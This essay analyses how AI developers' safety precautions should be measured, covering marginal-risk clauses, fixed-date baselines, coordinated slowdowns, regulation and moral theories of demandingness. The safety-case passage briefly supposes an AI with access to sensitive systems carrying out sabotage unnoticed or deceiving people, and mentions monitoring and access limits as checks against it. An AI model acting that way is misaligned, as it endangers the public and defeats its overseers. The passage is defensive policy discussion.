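A baseline of what is already available causes problems when it includes another company's AI. Suppose two firms have similar models, and the yearly chance of a major attack depends on which of these models are on the market.

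| Models on the market | Chance of an attack each year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Either one alone | 4% |
| Both | 4.5% |

If the public would accept a 2% chance, the two models together fail an absolute test. But each firm can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would reduce the risk by only half a point. Together the models add 3.5 points, so the two firms' calculations leave out 2.5 of them. In the two-firm race, each firm similarly assumed the other would race when it reported that precautions would cost it 15.

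OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows the company to consider other developers' safeguards when setting its own. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it may lower the safeguards it requires of itself for that type of danger. Doing so must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

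Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even if it never uses this clause, because its internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds to classify Astra.

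Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems matter less given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" ought to limit the argument to risks that Anthropic can't prevent. If a rival is cutting corners partly to keep up with Anthropic, Anthropic could prevent some of that risk by slowing down.

OpenAI limits how far its safeguards can fall, while Anthropic mainly adds steps to the decision to go ahead. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the total risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, how this affected its judgement, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, must both approve.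 Anthropic has also promised to say so when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, however little risk they add. The exception to this approach is its protections against ordinary chemical and biological weapons, which it plans to maintain or improve whatever its rivals do.

### Comparisons with a fixed date

Both companies also use baselines that rivals can't change. OpenAI treats a model as High risk for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic asks what a well-funded team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

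The baseline's date matters because AI improves in small steps. Suppose a novice would have a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, and each new generation of models adds one percentage point. A developer that calls a model dangerous when it adds two points would count the second generation as dangerous if it measures from 2021. If it measures from what is already available, no generation ever qualifies, even after ten generations have raised the chance to 11%.

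But OpenAI uses the fixed date only to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards. It could find that a model is dangerous compared with the 2021 baseline and then, under its clause on marginal risk, require weaker safeguards because a rival's model is already on sale.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research uses two baselines. Progress must be at least twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose progress used to be 10 points a year and would have slowed to 5, but AI tools kept it at 10. AI has doubled the pace that would otherwise have occurred, but progress is no faster than before. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that such a case would not count, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway acceleration and here the old trend might just continue.

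By November, there was evidence that Anthropic might have reached the threshold. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal work. It estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low but said they might already have crossed the threshold. A few days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current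 ones.

If a highly capable model is now imminent, Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead requires it to do so only if there is clear evidence that none of its rivals will soon have such a model. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic could conclude from this either that OpenAI will soon have such a model or that it won't. A company that would prefer not to delay has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are close.

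### How a standard tied to rivals can fall

In the two-firm example, each firm makes 85 if both take precautions. A developer with a clause like OpenAI's could make 95 by dropping its precautions, but its policy forbids this as long as its rival is careful. So it expects to make 85, and nobody describes its precautions as a sacrifice.

Then the rival drops its precautions. The developer's profit falls to 65, although its own conduct hasn't changed. It could make 80 by dropping its own precautions, and the clause now allows it to drop most of them. Its managers can present keeping the old precautions as a sacrifice of nearly 15, even though the precautions are as useful as they were when everyone called them adequate. If the developer gives them up, a third firm looking for a normal level of safety will find two lax firms.

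OpenAI's condition about overall risk may not prevent a slow decline in safety. Suppose a developer ignores any increase in risk of less than half a percentage point. Each year, a rival relaxes its safety measures and the developer follows, adding 0.4 points of risk. After five years, the developer has added 2 points without making what it would call a meaningful increase. If it had measured every change from the original level, it would have had to stop in the second year, when the total reached 0.8 points.

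The other conditions are more useful. A developer that must remain more protective than its rival can relax its safeguards, but not to the rival's level. If every developer had this clause and obeyed it, none would lower its standards, because each could do so only after another had. A decline would have to start with a developer that has no such rule, or with a mistake about what a rival is doing. The risk of such a mistake is presumably why OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation.

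A comparison with rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, but only if the safeguard would cost Anthropic no more than it costs the competitor. A safeguard that happens to suit one company's systems may therefore not spread.

### If only the careful hold back

Developers defend these clauses by saying that restraint can backfire. Anthropic made this argument again in June 2026, about AI that designs its own successors. It said that a slowdown would be good in itself, but that if the slowdown "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe" (Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes the passage to attack it).

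A lab makes the world less safe by slowing down only if its being in front does some good that outweighs the danger it creates. It isn't enough that rivals would carry on. In Gan's race model they do, and a lab that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe less likely. A leading lab might use its lead to do safety research that everybody can copy or to persuade governments to act, or the lab that replaced it might be much worse. Each of these is possible, but each needs evidence about that particular lab.

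The Mint columnist presses this point, asking why an explosion in AI's abilities would be any safer if it started at Anthropic. Any developer can also make the same argument. If five developers each believe that they are the most careful, at least four must be wrong, but all five will conclude that they should keep going.

Some critics think Anthropic doesn't mean what it says. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said the company wanted "it both ways", to talk about a pause while rushing ahead (Mint's *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI*). In November, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Marcus and other prominent figures signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build the technology it warns about while quietly weakening its safety pledges. Another signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, said Anthropic was boasting to prospective investors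 that this same technology was its "competitive advantage" (The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026)).

A company can consistently want to race when acting alone and want everyone to slow down. In the two-firm example, each firm makes more by racing, whatever the other does, but both would rather be careful together than race together. A better test of a company's sincerity is whether it will accept a binding arrangement when its rivals offer one, and what it does in the meantime to make an offer more likely.

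### Proposals to slow down together

Anthropic's June post called for AI labs, including Anthropic, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and asked all the leading labs to slow down voluntarily. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

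Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment.

Admitting evaluators doesn't slow anyone down, so it leaves most of the race unchanged, but it could make a slowdown easier to agree on. In the two-firm example, a firm has more to gain from breaking its promise if it can hide the breach for a year, and an on-site evaluator makes hiding it harder. Evaluators could also help trigger Anthropic's promise to be as safe as its careful competitors. That promise applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that they are careful, which is difficult to get from outside.

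At the end of September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It isn't legally binding, so although a company that ignores it risks embarrassment, rivals can't safely rely on its signature alone to predict what it will do.

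A shared regime could also make adequate safety cheaper. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need to secure the most capable models at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so that even well-funded attackers can't steal them. But it says developers under a credible shared regime would not need to treat one another as threats. Suppose a company would have to spend 30 on security, 10 of it to protect against rival labs. If those labs joined the regime, the company could save the 10 without being any less safe. In this respect the adequate-conditions baseline, like business as usual, depends on what other developers do.

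### When a precaution becomes law

The law can change every developer's baseline without needing them all to agree. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks their models create, and to protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit both sets of rules and says that some of its internal practices go beyond them.

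California's law, as passed in 2025, also uses what is already available as a baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a chemistry book. Other large AI models, such as a rival's chatbot, don't count as sources.

Suppose a new law requires every developer to publish a safety report that costs $2 million a year to prepare. Before the law, a company that wrote one voluntarily was $2 million a year worse off than under business as usual. Once the law is in force and the government enforces it, business as usual includes the report. Complying is then no longer a sacrifice, because the company could not have expected to keep the money. The company still pays the $2 million, and anyone judging whether the law is worth having should count it, because the right comparison for that question is a world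 without the law.

Weak enforcement can make breaking the law cheaper than obeying it. If a required report costs $2 million and a company that skips it has a 10% chance of a $5 million fine, the expected fine is only $0.5 million, so obeying leaves the company $1.5 million worse off than cheating would. EPA usually assumes full compliance with existing rules, which would put this cost at zero. That assumption seems right for deciding whether the company deserves compensation, but wrong for predicting whether it will obey.

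The law also costs some companies more than others. One that already wrote such reports pays nothing extra, while each of its less careful rivals must spend another $2 million. The careful company therefore gains from the law, which may be part of what critics mean when they accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". This gain doesn't show that the law is bad, because any rule that makes careless firms do what careful ones already do will help the careful ones.

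A company's own promise can enter the forecast in the same way. Suppose a developer has promised to pause if its model proves dangerous, and pausing would reduce its profit from 80 to 65. If the model does prove dangerous and everyone believes the promise, the forecast is already 65, so the pause doesn't lower it. If the company then withdraws the promise, the forecast rises to 80, and pausing would mean a sacrifice of 15. A company can't repeal a law, but it can change its own policy. Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting the trust, and did so four times in just over four months after the February rewrite. California's law binds a developer to its published framework only until the developer changes the framework and gives its reasons.

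### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry take roughly this form. For example, Anthropic recommends that when a company relies heavily on an AI with access to sensitive systems, the developer should make a strong argument that the AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. The argument might combine tests showing that the AI can't do this unnoticed, limits on what it can access, monitoring, and evidence that it doesn't tend to deceive people. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are good enough.

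A safety case can still contain a comparison. Anthropic wants developers to show that using a model won't make people "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, which requires a baseline. If the baseline is people using a rival's model, the safety case is in effect a marginal risk analysis. Whoever judges the case has to set the baseline as well as check the evidence.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that safety cases and its stricter demands for evidence slow its releases. Whether that delay looks like a cost depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, a six-month delay takes away six months of expected sales. If every release requires an approved safety case, the developer never expected those sales. Drug companies work under the second kind of rule. They spend years and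 a great deal of money on clinical trials before they can sell a new medicine, and they count the trials as part of the expense of making it.

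## Which baseline suits which judgement?

In the invented example, measure B is a set of partial precautions that the developer takes alone. The developer's profit is then 65, which is 15 less than under business as usual and 5 more than in adequate conditions. Suppose measure B also reduces the expected harm to outsiders by a net 16, because the developer's own systems do 22 less harm but some customers move to careless rivals, whose systems do 6 more.

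The right baseline for judging whether measure B is a loss depends on what the person asking wants to know. On this view, no baseline is correct for every purpose.

| Question | Baseline to use | Answer for measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Will the developer adopt it unforced? | Business as usual, ranked by the managers' preferences | Only if they would give up 15 for the added safety |
| Does anyone owe the developer compensation? | Adequate conditions | No |
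| Can morality require it? | Adequate conditions for duties not to harm, business as usual for duties to help | Yes |
| Does the developer deserve praise? | Business as usual, as the managers saw it | Some |
| Should a regulator count the loss? | Business as usual | Yes, all 15 |

### Will the developer adopt it?

A firm that wants only profit declines measure B, because carrying on as before pays 15 more. But a firm's managers may care about what adequate safety requires. Brennan and Sayre-McCord argue in *Do Normative Facts Matter . . . to What Is Feasible?* that people's moral judgements help determine which outcomes are feasible, because those judgements affect what people are willing to do.

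Brennan and Sayre-McCord's main example is Broome, who would avoid asking for sacrifices because governments are so unwilling to impose them. They accept that other motives often outweigh moral ones, but deny that a moral preference is like a preference for apples over oranges. People who disagree about right and wrong argue and sometimes change their minds, instead of simply trading as they could with fruit. People who act against their conscience tend to feel guilty. Some people find certain options unthinkable and would refuse them whatever they were offered. Most people also want others to think well of them.

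A forecast should therefore start from business as usual but rank the outcomes by the managers' preferences, which may include more than profit. If the managers would give up as much as 20 in profit for the safety that measure B brings, they prefer a profit of 65 with the precautions to 80 without them, so by Broome's own test they make no sacrifice. Investors with other preferences might still replace the managers.

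Moral motives also have more influence in some settings than in others. Brennan and Sayre-McCord imagine a voter who thinks a policy is right even though it would raise her taxes by $5,000 a year. If her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, voting for the policy costs her half a cent on average. Giving $5,000 to a good cause would cost her the full amount. A chief executive deciding on measure B is more like the donor, because her decision settles the matter. The same concern for safety might therefore be too weak to get the precautions adopted in a boardroom but strong enough to pass a law imposing them on every firm.

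Brennan and Sayre-McCord also warn that a deal without sacrifice can make a fairer outcome harder to reach later. Suppose people alive now have 80 under business as usual, 83 under such a deal and 75 under the fairest policy. They would lose 5 by moving straight to the fairest policy, but 8 by moving to it after the deal. Something similar could happen with AI. If the public paid the developer 30 to meet the full standard, its profit would rise from 80 to 90. Ending the payment later would cost it 30, while imposing the standard without payment at the start would cost it 20. Broome could reply that the deal prevents a lot of harm in the meantime, and Brennan and Sayre-McCord don't claim that the fairest policy is feasible now.

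They also argue that moral facts affect what is feasible, because anyone who thinks her moral judgements are justified must think they respond to what is right. A forecaster can leave open whether moral facts have this effect, because managers who wrongly believe that their safeguards are adequate will act just as they would if they were right.

### Does anyone owe the developer compensation?

If the army takes a farmer's truck to rescue flood victims, it should pay him for the days he went without it. He and the man who had to stop dumping rubbish next door are both worse off than under business as usual, but only the farmer had a right to what he lost.

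Comparison with business as usual therefore shows how much money would fully compensate the developer, and comparison with adequate conditions shows whether it has a claim to that money. Measure B costs the developer 15, but the developer still makes 5 more than it would if every firm met the standard, so nobody owes it compensation. This conclusion depends on the standard. If the right standard were more lenient and left the developer with 70, the developer would have a claim to 5.

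The case for using business as usual is stronger if a regulator imposes measure B only on this developer, because the developer could fairly object to being singled out. But the regulator could answer that objection by extending the rule to the developer's rivals. This would turn measure B into measure C and raise the developer's profit to 85 without any public money.

Although a government would not owe the firm this money, it might choose to pay 15 to get the precautions adopted, as Broome would pay the owners of fossil fuels. That amount is enough to make a profit-maximising firm willing to adopt them.

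### Can morality require it?

The demandingness objection is that a moral principle may require too much of people. People usually raise it against consequentialism, the view that we must always do whatever brings about the most good. In Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), Sally will die without a new kidney, and Joe has two healthy ones and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Consequentialism requires Joe to give Sally a kidney, and many people think this is too demanding. A developer might likewise object to a principle that reduces its profit by 15.

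Sobel looks at the case from Sally's side. If Joe may keep both kidneys, Sally loses more than he would have lost by giving one up, but people don't call a rule that lets him keep them too demanding on her. The objection that a moral rule demands too much works only if costs that morality requires someone to bear matter more than costs it allows others to suffer. Sobel argues that the objection assumes this and so cannot establish it.

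Who counts as losing something depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what will happen if Joe does nothing, he loses by giving Sally his kidney, and she loses nothing when he refuses, because she was going to die anyway. If the baseline is a world in which he gives it, she loses her life when he refuses. Sobel quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that possible winners and losers are in symmetrical positions if we measure sacrifice from the possible alternatives instead of the status quo. Similarly, the developer loses 15 if it adopts measure B, and outsiders lose 16 if it doesn't.

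The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* defends the objection. A demand applies to the person who has the duty, so only that person's costs determine how demanding it is. This explains why we call the rule demanding for Joe but not for Sally. But as Sobel says of a similar defence, this one doesn't explain why Joe's costs should matter more.

White (2017), in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, finds another difficulty. If there is a fixed limit to what morality can require, such as a tenth of a firm's profit, that limit is the same whether the firm's products endanger ten people or ten million. If the limit instead rises with the danger, the firm has to argue that this particular sacrifice is too large for the good it does. To object to measure B, it would have to argue that its sacrifice of 15 matters more than the outsiders' benefit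 of 16.

A developer also cannot excuse itself by pointing out that few firms would adopt measure B willingly. White discusses Brian McElwee's proposal that what morality requires of people should depend on how hard they find it to motivate themselves to do it. White replies that people's willingness to do something often depends on whether they already think it is their duty. Their upbringing and institutions also shape their motives, and may themselves deserve criticism. So a forecast that the developer will refuse the measure is poor evidence that it is morally permitted to refuse.

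### Doing more because others do less

Liam Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that the charge of excessive demands is little more than "an affirmation of the status quo". He thinks the real problem with consequentialism is unfairness, because it asks more of those who do their part when others don't. White sets out his argument in roughly these steps:

1. If everyone did their part and the results were fair, each person's share of the responsibility would be fair.
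2. That share remains a person's fair share when others do less.
3. Nobody should have to take on more than a fair share.
4. So a principle must not ask more of people because others fail to comply.

This is close to using adequate conditions as the baseline. Against that baseline, measure B requires no more than the developer's share. If the developer adopted the full standard alone, it would have 45 instead of 60, so it would lose 15 more than Murphy's condition allows.

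White rejects the third step. Someone who has to do extra work because others shirk can legitimately complain, but normally about the shirkers rather than the rule that requires the extra work. Limiting her duty may also shift the burden to the people who need help. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two people who could save a life for $10 each. If one refuses, Murphy's view implies that the other has no duty to spend $20. That is hard to accept, and it would be as hard to justify telling outsiders that they must bear a danger because the developer's rivals are careless.

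### Duties not to harm

Murphy's argument, like most of the debate on demandingness, is about duties to help others. Duties not to harm can also require great sacrifice. *Care and demandingness* imagines a driver who will die unless she reaches hospital, and can get there in time only by running someone over. Most people think she must let herself die. White points out that we don't usually regard such prohibitions as too demanding. *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018) partly disagrees, arguing that duties of respect and cooperation raise their own problems of demandingness, but that these problems can be solved.

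Philosophers disagree about whether costs to the agent can ever justify breaking a duty not to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three positions:

- Such costs count, but rarely enough to matter. If killing an innocent person were permissible only to save 100 strangers, it might be permissible to save 90 people including yourself.
- Such costs never count.
- Such costs count against some of these duties. For instance, you might be allowed to save yourself by turning a runaway trolley towards a bystander, but not by throwing someone in front of it.

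A developer would do best to rely on the last of these positions, because the harm its models do is usually an unintended side effect. The harm is also usually a risk rather than a certainty, and often requires a criminal to misuse the model. But the examples that support this position involve people saving their own lives, so they do little to show that a firm may expose strangers to serious danger for 15 in profit.

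Adequate conditions are therefore the better baseline when a precaution stops a developer's own models from hurting people. The developer was never entitled to profit at other people's expense by skipping the precaution. White's own view of demandingness supports the same conclusion. He thinks consequentialism is too demanding because it makes us answerable for everything we could have prevented. If nobody notices a drowning swimmer, the lifeguard is partly at fault in a way the other bathers aren't, because watching the water is the lifeguard's job. Likewise, a developer could be answerable for its own models without being answerable for other developers' models.

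### Duties to help

Developers can also help people whom their models don't endanger, for example by giving a safety tool to rivals or helping a bank trace scams that criminals wrote with another company's model. Costs matter more in these cases, and business as usual is the right baseline. *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* also measures the cost of helping from this baseline, and subtracts the helper's gains. If you ruin your shoes rescuing a child and the parents give you more than the shoes were worth, the rescue may have cost you nothing overall.

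The same paper describes a rescuer who could save 100 children but would suffer severe harm if he saved more than ten. He still has a duty to save ten. By the same reasoning, a developer that would suffer severe harm by helping with every problem should still help with those it can address without such harm.

The usual reasons for letting people put themselves first don't fit companies well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Samuel Scheffler appeals to the personal point of view, from which each of us cares especially about our own projects. Others argue that if we had to give up our bodies and time whenever someone else could make slightly better use of them, they wouldn't really be ours, or that we would matter only as a means to the general good. A company has no life to lead, and people create it as a means to their ends.

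An objection about demandingness has to be about a company's owners and staff, because they have lives to lead. If the loss of 15 means $15 million and 100,000 shareholders own equal shares, each of them loses $150. An engineer who loses her job loses much more. The company should perhaps help her find another, but it can do that without leaving outsiders in danger.

A developer may say that helping others would put it behind its competitors. In *Against Moderate Morality*, Berkey (2012) rejects a similar excuse, that rich people who give to the poor will fall behind other rich people. Developers have a somewhat better case, because a firm that falls behind can lose its customers and eventually close, while a rich person who falls behind is still rich. This is a reason to limit how much a developer must help others, but not to excuse it from taking precautions with its own models.

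### Does the developer deserve praise?

In *But Does It Hurt?*, Peter Murphy compares three people who each start giving another $10,000 a year to charity. Sally sells her car and moves to a smaller flat to afford it. Nora gives away the income from an inheritance she doesn't need. Brenda inherits a block of flats, gives away the money she makes and saves as its landlord, and is happier than before because she likes the tenants. Murphy argues that the hurt doesn't make Sally's gift a better act than the others, but that only Sally deserves the highest praise.

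If Sally's sacrifice made her act better, harm to an innocent person would improve the act, and Murphy can't think of anything that would explain this. He also imagines a Sally who gives the same amount but permanently resents the cost. This Sally deserves less praise, although her gifts do just as much good. The difference in praise must therefore be due to Sally herself and not to what she did.

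By this reasoning, we should judge measure B by the harm it prevents. Using a classifier that prevented as much harm for 1% of the compute bill would be at least as good an act, even if it earned the managers less praise. They earn no extra praise for choosing an expensive measure when a cheaper one would prevent as much harm. Murphy describes a donor who turns down a promotion, even though the raise would have covered her gift and the work would have been the same, and he finds her choice baffling.

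To decide whether managers deserve praise for a sacrifice, we have to measure their loss against business as usual, because managers who give up nothing they could have had are more like Nora than Sally. Their beliefs matter too. If they expected measure B to cost nothing and were annoyed to lose 15, they resemble the resentful Sally.

The managers of a firm that takes measure B deserve some credit for accepting a loss that their rivals avoid, even if the measure falls short of adequate safety and so of their duty. An act can be both required and praiseworthy. Murphy thinks that giving a kidney to a stranger can be among the best acts even if you promised to do it. Comparing measure B with adequate conditions helps to show that the managers deserve no credit for generosity beyond their duty. They may deserve less credit than Sally in any case, because most of the money belongs to the shareholders.

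### Should a regulator count the loss?

A cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses from a measure. For measure B, the figures might be as follows:

| Group | Change from business as usual |
|---|---|
| Developer | −15 |
| Rivals, which gain customers | +9 |
| Customers, some of whom switch to a product they like less | −3 |
| Outsiders | +16 |
| Total | +7 |

If a regulator used adequate conditions as the baseline only for the developer, she would replace −15 with +5 and get a total of 27. That would be a mistake, because the extra 20 comes from changing the baseline, not from measure B.

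The analysis should count profit that a firm earns by putting others at risk, even though this may seem wrong. A town that improves its street lighting, for example, doesn't put the burglars' losses in its budget. But the analysis already counts the harm to outsiders, so leaving out the profit would in effect penalise the developer twice. It could also lead to bad decisions. If measure B spared outsiders only 2 instead of 16, the total would be −7. Leaving out the developer's loss would raise the total to +8, and the regulator would approve a measure that does more harm than good.

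Counting the loss doesn't commit the regulator to compensating the developer for it. She can also report separately how much of the loss is profit the developer had no claim to, so that anyone who cares about fairness as well as the total can take that into account.

### Would one baseline be safer?

The main danger of choosing a baseline to fit the purpose is that people will pick whichever figure suits them. A developer could cite its loss of 35 against its present position when asking for compensation, and its gain of 5 against adequate conditions when telling the public that safety is affordable. Its critics could do the reverse. Using a single baseline would make this harder. Business as usual would be the natural choice because it is a forecast, which people can dispute with evidence, whereas they may never agree on what conditions are adequate.

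But using one baseline for every question gives wrong answers to some of them. If we always used business as usual, then the more a developer stood to gain from endangering people, the more the public would owe it. If we always used adequate conditions, we would predict that a profit-maximising firm would welcome measure B, because the firm comes out 5 ahead of that baseline. A single baseline wouldn't prevent self-serving figures either. A developer that inflated its business-as-usual forecast from 80 to 95 would double its apparent loss from 15 to 30.

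It would be better to settle the baseline for each question before anyone submits figures, and to hold every party to it. A regulator could announce that it will use a published safety standard as the baseline for compensation claims and expected profit as the baseline for forecasts of compliance. Developers could still argue that the standard is too strict, but they couldn't switch baselines after seeing the results.

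### Would it be better not to talk about sacrifice?

A more radical proposal is to stop asking whether measure B is a sacrifice and say only who gains and who loses relative to each baseline. The developer makes 15 less than if it had carried on as before, and 5 more than if every firm had met the standard. Outsiders face 16 less in expected harm than if the developer had carried on as before. People who disagree about which baseline is right can accept all three statements.

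This would also make it harder to overlook one side's losses. *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016) notes that so-called moderate views, which require little of the rich, impose extremely large losses on the worst-off. A developer that says measure B costs it 15 should likewise state what outsiders lose if it doesn't adopt the measure.

For prediction, compensation, moral requirement and cost-benefit analysis, such statements can replace the word "sacrifice" without leaving anything out, although we still need moral arguments to decide who should bear which loss. Praise, however, depends on why someone accepted a loss. A list of gains and losses would show the same figure for a developer that may have lost 15 because it tested its model properly and another that lost 15 because its advertising failed.
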